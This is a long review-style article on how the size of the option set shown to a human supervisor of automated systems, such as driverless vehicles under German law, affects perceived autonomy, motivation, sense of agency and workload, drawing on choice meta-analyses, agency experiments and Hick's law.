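# How the number of options offered to a human supervisor of an automated system affects perceived autonomy and motivation

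## What a supervisor chooses from, and how autonomy, motivation and workload are measured

In supervisory control, a person watches an automated system and steps in when it cannot continue alone. Engineers use it for drones, underwater robots, driverless vehicles and other machines. In many of these jobs, the supervisor (sometimes called an operator or overseer) picks from a list of actions drawn up by the system instead of steering by hand. An option is an action the supervisor can select at that moment, and the option set is all the options available at one decision. Designers can lengthen or shorten this set, and they usually do so with speed and errors in mind. Its length may also affect how the job feels to the supervisor, including whether the decisions still seem to be their own.

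German law on driverless vehicles provides an example of such a list. Germany created the job of technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) with a 2021 law, which the Library of Congress (2021) summarised in English. The Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909), last amended in May 2026, now defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and release driving manoeuvres for it.

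If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get round a parked van, the Act requires it to enter a "minimal risk state", which means stopping in the safest place available with its hazard lights on. It must then propose possible manoeuvres and send enough data for the supervisor to decide whether to release one. The supervisor has no duty of constant monitoring, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), so the vehicle has to alert them. For other kinds of breakdown, the Act also allows the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre for the vehicle to carry out. The vehicle must still check the instruction first, and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone.

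The clause sets no number of manoeuvres for the vehicle to propose. It uses the plural for the manoeuvres the vehicle proposes and the singular for the one the supervisor releases, so one proposal and five would both seem to satisfy it. A supervisor who receives a single proposal can still release it, leave the vehicle standing or deactivate the vehicle. But elsewhere the Act obliges the supervisor to release a proposed manoeuvre once the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic safety. The screen can therefore offer options that the job does not permit, and only the options on the screen are easy to count.

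*Human‑centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype workplace with seven screens, built at the German Aerospace Center and tested in simulation with 34 people who had the engineering background the law requires of a technical supervisor. The three tasks offered the supervisor different kinds of options. In the first, the vehicle has stopped at a puddle because it mistook reflected buildings for an obstacle, and the supervisor looks at the video and clears it to drive on. In the second, a parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the supervisor draws a path around it by setting points on a map. In the third, the road is closed, and the supervisor picks one of several proposed routes. The researchers expected the first task to be less work than the second, which is plausible, but the two also differ in the traffic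 situation and the amount of manual input, so comparing them would reveal little about the effect of the number of options.

### The levels-of-automation scale

The usual way to describe such arrangements is by level of automation, a scale of how much of a decision the machine makes, from none to all. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on underwater machines that a person controls remotely, set out the levels in a three-page table. Most people know them from the shorter list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column below adds what each level means for the option set.

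| Level | What the computer does | What the person can choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Whatever the person can think of and carry out |
| 2 | Offers every alternative | The full list |
| 3 | Cuts the list down | A few alternatives |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | One suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Yes or no |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | A veto with a deadline |
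| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing beforehand |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Nothing beforehand |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | Nothing beforehand |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Levels 2 to 5 of this scale differ largely in how many options the machine offers. It offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4, and at level 5 it asks the person to approve or reject that one. Level 1 is an exception, because the machine offers no options and the person has the most freedom. The number of options offered is therefore a poor guide to a person's control unless we also know what they could do without the list.

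Level 4 has a similar gap. In the short list, the computer suggests one alternative, but it is unclear whether the others are still available. In a "revised" paraphrase on PetroWiki, an oil-industry wiki and not a strong authority on this subject, the computer suggests several options at level 4 and recommends one, so the supervisor can still choose any of them. Two designers could therefore build quite different systems and both call them level 4.

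Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the original table contained more detail than the short list. It had separate columns for the human and the computer, and it divided a decision into functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting one, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party what happened. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also separates generating options from selecting one. The distinction matters because Johnson and colleagues doubt that getting the options is a lesser job than choosing among them. They ask who holds the power if the machine filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. On this view, a supervisor at level 3 may control less than the scale implies. This is less of a concern where the supervisor has independent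 information, such as the camera feeds in the German prototype, because someone who can see the road can notice that an obvious way round is missing from the list.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided automation by type. A machine can gather information, analyze it, make a decision or carry it out, and it can take over each of these tasks to a different degree. The number of options offered to a supervisor is mainly a feature of the decision stage. If two supervisors each have four options, but one sees raw video and the other sees a finished diagnosis, a difference in how they feel about the job need not come from the options.

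### Ways of changing an option set

"Fewer options" can describe several designs. The simplest is to remove the unwanted action from the screen, and a supervisor who never saw it may not miss it. Greying out leaves the action visible but unselectable. Both methods reduce the number of selectable options equally, but greying out also shows the supervisor exactly what the system has withheld. That could cause resentment, or it could reassure someone who would otherwise wonder what was missing. An experiment would have to use both methods to determine which.

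Ranking or recommending options does not change how many there are. A ranked list puts the options in order, while a recommendation marks one of them, and the supervisor can still choose another. Both are forms of decision support, a term that also covers systems that remove options before the person decides. In the workplace that Schrank and colleagues tested, each request for help came with a suggested kind of action, such as giving clearance or selecting another route. Under time pressure, a supervisor may take the suggestion every time, in which case a list of six options has much the same effect as a list of one. A supervisor who distrusts a recommendation can still ignore it, but cannot select an option that the system has greyed out.

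A designer can also add a veto or a manual mode. A veto lets the supervisor stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. If the supervisor does nothing, the machine waits when it needs approval (level 5) but acts when the supervisor only has a veto (level 6). A manual mode lets the supervisor compose an action that was not on any list. In the blocked-lane task, for example, the supervisor can draw a path using points on the map, and counting the possible paths would not be useful. A supervisor may have more freedom with a short list and a manual mode than with a long list alone.

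The number of options per decision is also separate from the number of decisions. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 scale was for what its title called "a single elemental decisive step". It does not cover how often such steps occur. A supervisor who gets forty requests an hour with one proposal each has fewer options per decision than one who gets a single request an hour with six options, but a much heavier workload. Schrank and colleagues simulated that kind of pressure by adding a memory task to the driving task. Participants heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the one before it, or the one two places back. In Germany, the Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, but not how many manoeuvres were on offer.

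Counting interventions does not solve the problem. In *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance*, a master's project, Qasemzadeh (2026) gave 160 people one of three versions of an exam-registration site. They could configure everything themselves, edit a suggestion, or only accept, reject or re-select what the system had set up. People intervened fewer times in the last two versions. Qasemzadeh warns that a low count can mean that people were satisfied with the output or that they lacked the opportunity to intervene. The project also counted every edited field as an intervention, so a higher count would be expected in the version where people filled in the fields themselves.

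### What researchers measure

Much of the thinking about how option sets affect people rests on self-determination theory, which explains motivation in terms of three basic psychological needs. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes autonomy as the need to have choices and initiate one's own actions, competence as the need to take on tasks of the right difficulty and achieve the results one wants, and relatedness as the need to belong and form bonds with other people. A shorter list most obviously affects autonomy, but it can also support competence by helping a supervisor succeed more often, or undermine it by making the task so easy that success is no achievement. The length of the list has little to do with relatedness, though relatedness may matter a good deal to someone who works alone in a control room.

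The outcomes need to be distinguished because everyday words such as "control" and "engagement" can refer to several of them. The sample items below come from the questionnaire of Faas and colleagues, who adapted them from older questionnaires and used a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

| Outcome | What it means | Sample item or method |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | The feeling that one's decisions are one's own | "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently." |
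| Sense of agency | The feeling of causing an action and its outcome | A rating of felt control, or a judgement of time |
| Intrinsic motivation | Wanting to do a task for its own sake | "I have fun performing the task." |
| Meaningfulness | The feeling that one's work is important and worth doing | "The work I do is important." |
| Satisfaction | Contentment with the work | "I feel fulfilled performing the task." |
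| Workload | The mental effort and time pressure a task imposes | "The task was mentally demanding." |

The time judgements in the second row rely on intentional binding, people's tendency to judge the gap between their own action and its outcome as shorter than it is. Intentional binding is a disputed measure of agency.

On the second, reverse-scored item of Faas and colleagues' autonomy scale, people say whether the available actions restrict them so much that they can hardly make their own decisions. Someone looking at a screen with one active button and five inactive ones could agree simply because that describes the screen, without feeling much about it. Part of any drop in the autonomy score may therefore reflect what people saw rather than how they felt. The motivation item covers only fun, and a supervisor can care about doing a job well without enjoying it. Motivation and satisfaction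 are distinct, but one question for each was not enough to separate them. The answers correlated so strongly (0.87) that the researchers reported only motivation.

Workload has the most established instrument, the NASA Task Load Index, which asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Schrank and colleagues used it after every trial, while Faas and colleagues kept only mental demand and time pressure. The choice of items matters particularly when the supervisor has few options. A supervisor with one permitted action may have less to think about but feel more frustrated. The two-item version would miss the frustration, and a total over all six items might show no change because the two effects cancelled out. A lower score is also not always better, since Schrank and colleagues note that too little work causes boredom, just as too much causes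 stress.

The puddle example shows how much these measures can differ. The supervisor presses the button and the vehicle drives off, so the sense of having caused something may be strong. Perceived autonomy may still be weak, because the vehicle proposed the manoeuvre and the law leaves almost no choice about the answer. The workload is low. Whether the work feels meaningful probably depends more on helping the stranded passengers than on the number of buttons, and whether it is enjoyable may depend on how many puddles there have been that day. Changing the option set can affect one of these measures without affecting another. Faas and colleagues, for example, found that a single selectable action for a drone lowered perceived autonomy but left reported motivation unchanged.

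## The case for offering more options

According to self-determination theory, people need autonomy, and they enjoy a task more and stick at it longer when they feel their actions are their own choice. Letting them choose is the obvious way to produce that feeling. A supervisor who can pick from four manoeuvres should therefore feel that the decision is more their own, and be more motivated to do the job, than one who can only approve a single proposal. On this view, each added option helps, provided the supervisor might have some reason to select it.

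The idea that choice motivates people predates the theory, and *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) traces it through several decades of psychology. The paper quotes DeCharms, who wrote in 1968 that someone who sees his behaviour as his own choice "will cherish that behavior and its results". In 1965, Zimbardo and colleagues had found that people minded eating grasshoppers or giving themselves electric shocks less when they felt they had chosen to do it. This finding is encouraging for supervisors of automated systems, whose work consists largely of interruptions.

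Taking options away may do more harm than never offering them. According to Brehm's reactance theory (1966), people who lose an option want it more and think less of the ones that remain. If so, cutting a supervisor's list from six options to two would be worse than starting with two, and greying out an action would be riskier than leaving it off the screen.

Economists also argue, independently of autonomy, that a longer list is more likely to contain something that suits the person choosing. For a supervisor, the best option depends mostly on the road rather than on personal taste, as it would for a shopper. If the vehicle has proposed two ways round a parked van and missed a safer one, adding the safer one is useful. Once the best manoeuvre is on the list, only the autonomy argument gives a reason to add more options.

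*On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a 2024 review, presents both arguments and links larger numbers of options to higher intrinsic motivation, better performance and greater life satisfaction. In one experiment it cites, half of the students chose one of six puzzles, while the researchers assigned a puzzle to the rest. The students who chose were more motivated and did better. The review counts this as evidence for offering more options, but the experiment only compared having a choice with having none, because every student who chose had the same number of puzzles to choose from. Much of the evidence for offering more options has this weakness.

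### Having a choice at all

Patall and her co-authors pooled 41 experiments published between 1974 and 2004, all from the United States and Canada. In each, some participants chose something about a task, such as which word puzzle to do or what music to play during an aerobics class, and others had no choice. Many experimenters measured intrinsic motivation by pretending the session was over, leaving the participant alone with the task and other things to do, and timing how long the participant spent on the task. Others asked participants how interesting or enjoyable the task was.

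To combine such different measures, Patall and colleagues converted each result into a *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The average *d* for intrinsic motivation was 0.30 under a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the experiments estimate one true effect, and 0.36 under a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between experiments. The random-effects model is more plausible here because the results varied much more than chance would produce. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.36 means the average person with a choice was more motivated than about 64% of the people without one.

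The true figure may be lower. The effect in unpublished studies was about half that in published ones (0.20 versus 0.41). When the researchers adjusted for results that might be missing from the literature, the average fell to between 0.21 and 0.24, which is small but still reliable.

Choice also raised perceived competence (0.59), task performance (0.32) and effort (0.22). Data on other outcomes that matter to a supervisor are scarce. Only one study measured satisfaction, and it found almost no difference (0.08). Three measured pressure or tension, and their average effect was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. We can infer little about workload from either measure.

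Two findings make the result harder to apply to paid jobs. When participants received a reward unrelated to their choice, choice had almost no effect (-0.01, from five samples), though a salary differs from a prize for doing a laboratory puzzle. The effect was also smaller for adults than for children (0.25 against 0.55), although this difference was reliable only in the fixed-effect model. The study closest to supervisory work may be Becker (1997), in which 41 auditors worked on bankruptcy predictions. Auditors who could choose between two financial ratios for the calculation scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on motivation than those who could not.

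The effect also depended on the kind of choice. It was largest (0.59) for choices with no bearing on how well people learned or did the task, such as the name of a character in a mathematics game, and smallest (0.16) for choices between whole activities. Patall and colleagues suggest that trivial choices may be less tiring, or that people use them to express who they are.

A screen that recommends one manoeuvre might weaken the effect of choice. In ten of the samples, the experimenters nudged people towards one option or made it plainly more attractive than the rest, and the effect was 0.20. It was 0.37 in experiments that left people free to choose and gave each person in the no-choice group whatever a paired person in the choice group had picked. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because experiments with neither nudging nor pairing averaged only 0.23.

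Knowing about unavailable options may also matter. Choice had a larger effect when the comparison group knew of the alternatives (0.36) than when it did not (0.24). This fits reactance theory and, for motivation alone, would favour hiding an unavailable action over greying it out. But the difference is no longer reliable in the random-effects model, so it is weak evidence for that design choice.

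### Options per choice and choices per task

Patall and colleagues also sorted the experiments by the number of options per choice and, separately, by the number of choices each person made. A supervisor who picks a route, then a speed, then a stopping place has made three choices, however many options each one had. The table shows each effect on intrinsic motivation compared with people who had no choice.

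| What participants had | Samples | Average *d*, fixed-effect | Average *d*, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options per choice | 10 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Three to five options per choice | 13 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| More than five options per choice | 18 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| One choice | 21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Two to four choices | 12 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Five or more choices | 12 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Choices with three to five options had the largest effect, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. They fell just short of the usual significance threshold in the fixed-effect model and well short in the random-effects model (*p* = 0.20). The rise from two options to three to five slightly supports offering longer lists, but anyone arguing for them would have to explain why the effect does not keep rising beyond five.

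Even the low figure for two options may have little to do with the number of options. Five of those ten samples came from experiments in which people chose between whole activities, the kind of choice with the weakest effect, and none came from experiments with trivial choices, which had the strongest effect. The meta-analysis compares experiments that differed in many ways, and Patall and colleagues warn against inferring causes from such comparisons.

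The group with more than five options is also mixed, since seven of its samples offered no list. In one study, people set their own target score for a word maze and could name any number. This is more like a manual mode than a long menu. The open-ended choices had about the same effect as the long lists (0.27 against 0.21 in the fixed-effect model), so there is no sign here that people need a list to benefit from choosing.

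The result for the number of choices is more robust. Making two to four choices had a clearly larger effect than making one, whichever model the researchers used. The evidence that the effect then declines is weaker, because the drop at five or more choices was reliable only in the fixed-effect model.

These results are harder to apply to supervisors. They might equally support splitting a decision into parts, so that the supervisor picks the route and then the speed, or sending more requests for help, which would also raise workload. People made fewer than ten choices in most of these experiments, and at most 28 in any of them. They typically chose before starting the task, whereas a supervisor's task is to make choices, perhaps dozens in every shift.

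### Longer and shorter lists compared

Reibstein and Youngblood (1975) tested the effect of extra options in *Number of choices and perceived decision freedom as a determinant of satisfaction*. They asked 72 college students to choose a soft drink flavour from either a smaller or a larger set. The students with the larger set felt freer in their decision and drank more, but they did not report being more satisfied.

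This result only partly supports the view that more options are better. The list had the predicted effect on the feeling of freedom, but the study found no matching difference in satisfaction. Faas and colleagues found a similar split between autonomy and motivation in their drone experiment. But Reibstein and Youngblood had only about 36 students in each group, so they could have missed anything short of a fairly large difference in satisfaction.

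A much larger and more recent experiment gives the view more support. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) offered 652 people in Hong Kong one, four or sixteen online mental health exercises. Everyone could also decline. Those offered one exercise therefore had a yes-or-no decision, much like a supervisor who receives a single proposal.

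People offered four or sixteen exercises had more than three times the odds of practising compared with people offered only one (odds ratios of 3.12 and 3.83). They were also more satisfied with their decision, by 0.24 standard deviations with four exercises and 0.36 with sixteen. Most of the gain in satisfaction came from the increase from one exercise to four. The margins of error for the two satisfaction figures overlap heavily, so it is doubtful how much the other twelve exercises added.

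Yeung and colleagues found that, among people with more symptoms of anxiety, those offered sixteen exercises liked the one they chose better and reported more improvement afterwards than those offered a short list. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that anxiety leaves less capacity for comparing options. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it at least counts against the assumption, found in the literature on choice overload, that a person under strain always wants fewer options.

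Their explanation is that a longer list was more likely to contain an exercise that would relieve the particular distress a person felt, and that people in distress had more to gain from finding it. This explanation doesn't require any effect on autonomy. It also makes the result harder to apply to supervision, where the right manoeuvre depends little on the supervisor's own needs. If a vehicle is good at proposing manoeuvres, the right one will usually be among its first few, so a longer list would help little.

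### Keys, tones and the feeling of control

In another group of experiments, participants press keys that all do much the same thing, so no key suits them better than another. If the number of keys still makes a difference, the effect should come from the choosing itself. These experiments measure the sense of agency, often through intentional binding.

Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, analysed the responses of 23 students who watched a clock hand go round every 2.5 seconds and pressed a key when they felt like it. A tone followed 200 milliseconds later. In some blocks, the students could press only one particular key, while in others they could choose from three or seven. Afterwards they reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. Other blocks had only a key press or only a tone, to show how people time each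 event on its own. Binding is how far the perceived times of the press and the tone shift towards each other when the two occur together.

The average errors that Barlas and Obhi report imply overall binding of about 12 milliseconds with one key, 30 with three and 67 with seven. Only the difference between seven keys and one was reliable, although they describe the increase as steady. That result depended on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. It would have narrowly missed the threshold on an ordinary two-tailed test (*t* was 1.998, and the threshold is 2.074).

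Another problem with the climb is that much of the apparent advantage of seven keys comes from how the students judged the timing of key presses that had no outcome, so it is questionable evidence about the feeling of causing one. When a tone followed, they judged their key presses to be 11 to 13 milliseconds earlier than they were, regardless of the number of keys. In the blocks without a tone, their judgments were 36 milliseconds early with one key, 19 with three and 58 with seven.

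The judgements of the tone are easier to interpret. The tone seemed to come 24 milliseconds earlier than a tone on its own when participants had three keys to choose from, 20 milliseconds earlier when they had seven, and 11 milliseconds later when they had only one. Having a choice of keys made a difference, but increasing the number from three to seven had no further effect.

Barlas and Kopp (2018), in *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, tested smaller numbers of options and also asked people directly how much control they felt. On each trial, the 22 participants saw one to four arrows on a screen and pressed one of the corresponding arrow keys. An arrow then appeared in the middle of the screen with a beep. Half the time it pointed in the direction of the pressed key, regardless of how many keys had been available. In one part of the experiment,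 participants estimated the delay between the key press and the arrow, and in another they rated their control over the arrow from 1 to 6.

| Keys available | Average estimate of the delay (milliseconds) | Average control rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 432 | 3.32 |
| Two | 419 | 3.50 |
| Three | 413 | 3.70 |
| Four | 407 | 3.87 |

This is the clearest support for the idea that each added option has an effect. The same people worked with all four set sizes in random order, and both measures moved steadily in the predicted direction, with reliable trends. The extra keys did not slow people down much. Average reaction times stayed between 511 and 530 milliseconds, with no reliable difference.

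However, this effect was small compared with that of the arrow. People rated their control at 4.40 when the arrow matched the key and 2.80 when it did not, a difference of 1.60 points, which is about three times the gain from having four keys instead of one. Participants with one permitted key and a matching arrow gave an average rating of 4.16, while those with four keys and the wrong arrow gave 3.02. If anything similar holds for supervisors, they will feel more in control of a vehicle that reliably carries out the one manoeuvre it proposes than of one that offers four and then does something unexpected.

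The ratings also rose even though people had no more actual control, since the arrow was just as likely to be wrong with four keys as with one. As with Faas and colleagues' autonomy scale, part of the increase may reflect what people saw on the screen rather than how they felt.

A longer list does not necessarily make people overconfident. To support the power of choice, Patall and colleagues had cited work by Langer from 1975, in which choosing made people more confident even when chance decided the outcome. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected this effect to be robust, but found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it improved their chances. The exceptions came from people who already believed, wrongly, that identical options were different. A supervisor with four options may therefore report more control without being more hopeful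 of getting the vehicle moving.

There is a more basic objection to the evidence from time judgements. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) compared how long the interval before a sound or visual signal seemed after a voluntary movement, a passive movement, or an outside event that the participant only perceived. The researchers made the signal equally predictable in all three cases, which earlier experiments had often failed to do. If binding reflects intention, the interval should seem shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one, but it did not. Both kinds of movement made the interval seem shorter than an outside event did. Kong and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from how people combine sensations and predict when things will happen.

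If Kong and colleagues are right, Barlas and Obhi's study provides little evidence about agency, because it measured only time estimates. Barlas and Kopp's control ratings would still count as evidence. But Kong and colleagues did not vary the number of options, and their account does not explain why time estimates shrank as the number of keys increased. Something about choosing seems to change how people judge time, but it may not be their sense of agency.

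In two experiments reported by Utrecht University researchers in *Choice effects on temporal binding of action and outcomes* (2024), limiting people's choice weakened temporal binding, but the effect gradually disappeared over time. Earlier studies had produced mixed results on whether having less choice weakens binding. The researchers tested whether the differences depended on how far people think of an action in terms of its consequences, or on whether they report the interval between the action and its outcome as a number or on a slider, but neither clearly explained the mixed results.

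That last finding deserves more attention than the dispute over what binding measures, because experiments on the sense of agency are shorter than a supervisor's shift. If the effect of a restricted choice wears off with practice, a supervisor who dislikes a short list in the first hour may have stopped noticing it by the end of the week. Another possibility is that people stop paying attention to the timing task. Only ratings of control collected over a much longer period could distinguish between these explanations, and job autonomy over months is a separate subject with its own evidence.

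### Letting a driver step in

None of these experiments involved a machine that could use people's help. *Strong Together* (2020), a driving simulator study, comes closer. It starts from the premise that automated vehicles are sometimes too cautious. One might wait at a crosswalk for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, when a human driver would see at once that it was safe to go. The researchers wanted to know whether the person in the vehicle could help with such decisions without taking over the driving, and whether this would make the journey more enjoyable.

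Each of the 24 participants travelled the same route under four conditions, meeting a crosswalk with a pedestrian who never crossed and a left turn through oncoming traffic. In the fully automatic condition, they could not intervene. In the take-over condition, they could push a lever on the steering wheel at any time to drive manually. The other two conditions let them influence the vehicle through a touchscreen while it went on driving. One screen had two buttons, "Go" and "Stop". The other opened a dialogue in which the vehicle explained what it was waiting for and asked for help, such as selecting a gap in the traffic. With either screen, the vehicle remained responsible for safety and would not turn into a gap that was too small.

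| Condition | Perceived autonomy | Overall workload | Time for the whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 1.65 | 16.9 | 185 seconds |
| "Go" and "Stop" buttons | 3.76 | 39.0 | 139 seconds |
| Dialogue with a choice of gaps | 3.85 | 35.4 | 152 seconds |
| Manual take-over | 4.28 | 42.1 | 140 seconds |

Giving people two buttons instead of no way to act raised perceived autonomy by more than two points. Full manual control, with a steering wheel and pedals, added only about half a point more. People also felt more competent in all three conditions that allowed them to intervene. This suggests that workplace designers may achieve most of the benefit by offering just a few options.

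The two screens allow a rougher comparison of the number of options. At the left turn, "Go" made the vehicle take the next safe gap, while the dialogue let participants choose among the gaps. The dialogue offered more options, but perceived autonomy was almost the same. It also required more reading and more steps, which could have cancelled out a benefit from the extra options. Some participants found it cumbersome. At the crosswalk, participants took an average of 24 seconds with the dialogue and 13 with the buttons. This delay presumably came from the conversation and not the length of the list, since the only decision there was whether to drive on.

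The conditions that allowed intervention gave people more autonomy, but overall workload was more than twice as high in each of them as in the automatic drive, and they required much more attention. Participants seem to have thought the extra effort worthwhile. On average they ranked the automatic drive last, and in interviews they described it as slow, dull and boring. Pleasure did not reliably increase with autonomy, however. It was higher with the dialogue (3.18) and with manual take-over (3.15) than in the automatic drive (2.65), but the researchers report no such difference for the two buttons, even though participants ranked that version slightly ahead of the others.

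The time savings may depend on the test's design. The researchers programmed the automatic vehicle to wait 30 seconds for a pedestrian who was not going to cross, and asked participants to arrive as soon as they comfortably could, so almost any way of intervening would have saved time. If the vehicle had been right to wait, the same buttons might have saved no time, or caused some alarm.

The participants were also sitting in the vehicle and would have felt every delay. A remote supervisor handles other people's journeys, perhaps dozens in a shift, and may see a request to intervene as one more demand instead of a relief from boredom. In *Strong Together*, the person decided whether to step in. A remote supervisor does not have that choice when a vehicle stops and asks for help, whichever options it offers.

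Six participants said that the buttons did not give them enough control. Others wanted to be able to take over completely, or found that the screens left too little freedom in complex situations. One comment on each screen was that it gave only an impression of control.

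## The case for offering fewer options

Every option on a supervisor's screen takes time to read and compare with the others, and the vehicle may be blocking a lane in the meantime. A shorter list can also prevent errors, because supervisors can't select a bad option that the system has left out. These two arguments lead to different designs. Removing almost any option saves time, but to prevent errors the system should remove only the bad ones, so someone has to know in advance which ones are bad.

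Consumer researchers have added psychological arguments, which *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) collects. As a list grows, its best options tend to become more alike, which makes choosing harder. The runner-up is also likely to be better, so the person has more to regret. Long lists may also raise expectations that no option can meet, and a choice between similar leading options is harder to justify. Justification could matter a good deal to a supervisor who has to explain after an accident why they released one manoeuvre and not another.

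### How long it takes to choose

The classic evidence on time is Hick's law, which describes how quickly people respond to one of several possible signals. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, a review, the original data came from experiments that the German philosopher Merkel conducted in 1885. Participants rested their fingers on ten keys. When they saw an Arabic numeral from 1 to 5 or a Roman one from I to V, they lifted the finger that belonged to it. Hick, and later Hyman, noticed that response times in such tasks grow with the logarithm of the number of possible signals. A common way of writing the law is:

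*RT* = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1)

Here *RT* is the response time and *n* is the number of options. The constant *a* is the time taken by steps whose duration doesn't depend on the number of options, such as seeing the signal and moving the finger. The slope *b* is the extra time per bit, where a bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Hick added the 1 because he counted "no signal" as a possibility. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives a more recent version that keeps the constant and drops the 1.

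The slope differs from task to task. The table uses 150 milliseconds per bit, purely as an example.

| Options | Bits, log₂(*n* + 1) | Extra time compared with one option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 88 milliseconds |
| 4 | 2.32 | 198 milliseconds |
| 6 | 2.81 | 271 milliseconds |

At this slope, a supervisor would be about a quarter of a second slower with six buttons than with one. Most of that delay comes from the first few added buttons, and going from four to six adds only 73 milliseconds. The delay might matter for a drone about to crash, a situation in which Faas and colleagues measured decision times directly, but it hardly matters for a driverless car that has already stopped behind a parked van. Even if the slope were ten times as steep, the difference between one option and six would be under three seconds.

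The formula also treats all options as equally likely to be right. If one of six manoeuvres is right 90% of the time and the others share the rest equally, the uncertainty is about 0.7 bits, compared with 2.6 bits when all six are equally likely. If response time follows the amount of information, as the law implies, adding options that are rarely right should slow responses only slightly.

Practice weakens the law further. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that the effect of the number of options can become undetectable when the link between signal and response is very simple or over-learned. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites findings that well-trained people respond equally fast however many choices they have.

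Some of the speed advantage of having fewer options comes from repetition. When there are fewer possible signals, each one appears more often and at shorter intervals. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) held frequency and recency constant for some of the signals, and the effect of set size on them shrank by about two-thirds but did not disappear. A supervisor who has six buttons but uses two of them for nearly everything may therefore be almost as fast with those two as someone who has only those two. The supervisor would be slower with the rarely used buttons, which is a problem if they are for emergencies.

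All of this concerns options that people know beforehand, as Merkel's participants knew which finger went with which numeral. A supervisor who has used a fixed panel of buttons for a few weeks is in much the same position. A supervisor who receives four newly computed routes has to check each one against the video, so the time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of routes. If each check takes three seconds, six routes take 18 seconds. This is a better argument for a short list than Hick's law, but the supervisor can stop at the first acceptable route, and if a single proposal turns out to be unsafe, getting another takes more time.

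### Looking for the right answer, or choosing freely

In Merkel's task, each signal had one correct response. *The neurophysiology underlying Hick's law* (2026) tested whether the number of options has the same effect when people can choose whichever response they like. It compared forced and free choices among two, four and eight alternatives while recording participants' brain activity with EEG. With forced choices, response times and error rates both rose steeply as the number of alternatives increased. Free choices were faster, and the number of alternatives affected them less.

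In the recordings, an early brain response called the N2 also depended on the number of alternatives only when the choice was forced. The researchers interpret this to mean that people making a forced choice search the alternatives for the prescribed one, while people making a free choice settle a conflict between actions they could equally well take.

Shortening a list of options to improve speed and accuracy is easier to justify in dangerous situations than in routine ones. If only one of six manoeuvres is safe, the supervisor has to find it, and a longer list means more time and more chances to be wrong. If all six are safe and get the passengers home at about the same time, the supervisor can pick any of them, so the extra options should do little harm.

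Free choices can also be slower than instructed ones. In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, people took 0.86 seconds on average when the task specified which option to take, and 1.10 seconds when they chose for themselves. In an experiment from Barlas's (2016) doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Freedom and Choice in Action Selection*, 46 people pressed one of four arrow keys. They took 587 milliseconds when told which key to press and 636 when they chose. Perhaps following the instructions in these two experiments required little searching, whereas finding the prescribed response among eight takes effort.

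### Whether more options feel like more effort

A choice that takes longer does not necessarily feel harder. In *The effects of freedom of choice in action selection*, Barlas, Hockley and Obhi (2017) had participants either follow an instruction or choose freely among two, three or four actions, each of which produced a pleasant or unpleasant tone. They also asked participants how much mental effort it took to select an action. Participants were slower when they chose freely than when they followed an instruction, but choosing freely felt less effortful.

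The results from Barlas and colleagues are a problem for the claim that a shorter list lightens the workload. Participants who had no choice reported the most effort. They also felt the least control, and the feeling of control rose with the number of options. The two results may be largely unrelated, because felt effort did not correlate significantly with either the control ratings or the time judgements.

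Following an instruction also involves work that choosing freely doesn't, because the person has to read the instruction and carry out someone else's selection. Approving a single proposed manoeuvre involves similar work, and checking another party's idea may well be more tiring than having one's own. But the experiment made free choice unusually easy, because it had no wrong keys. Choosing among four manoeuvres when one leads into oncoming traffic would presumably feel like more effort than choosing among four keys that all play tones.

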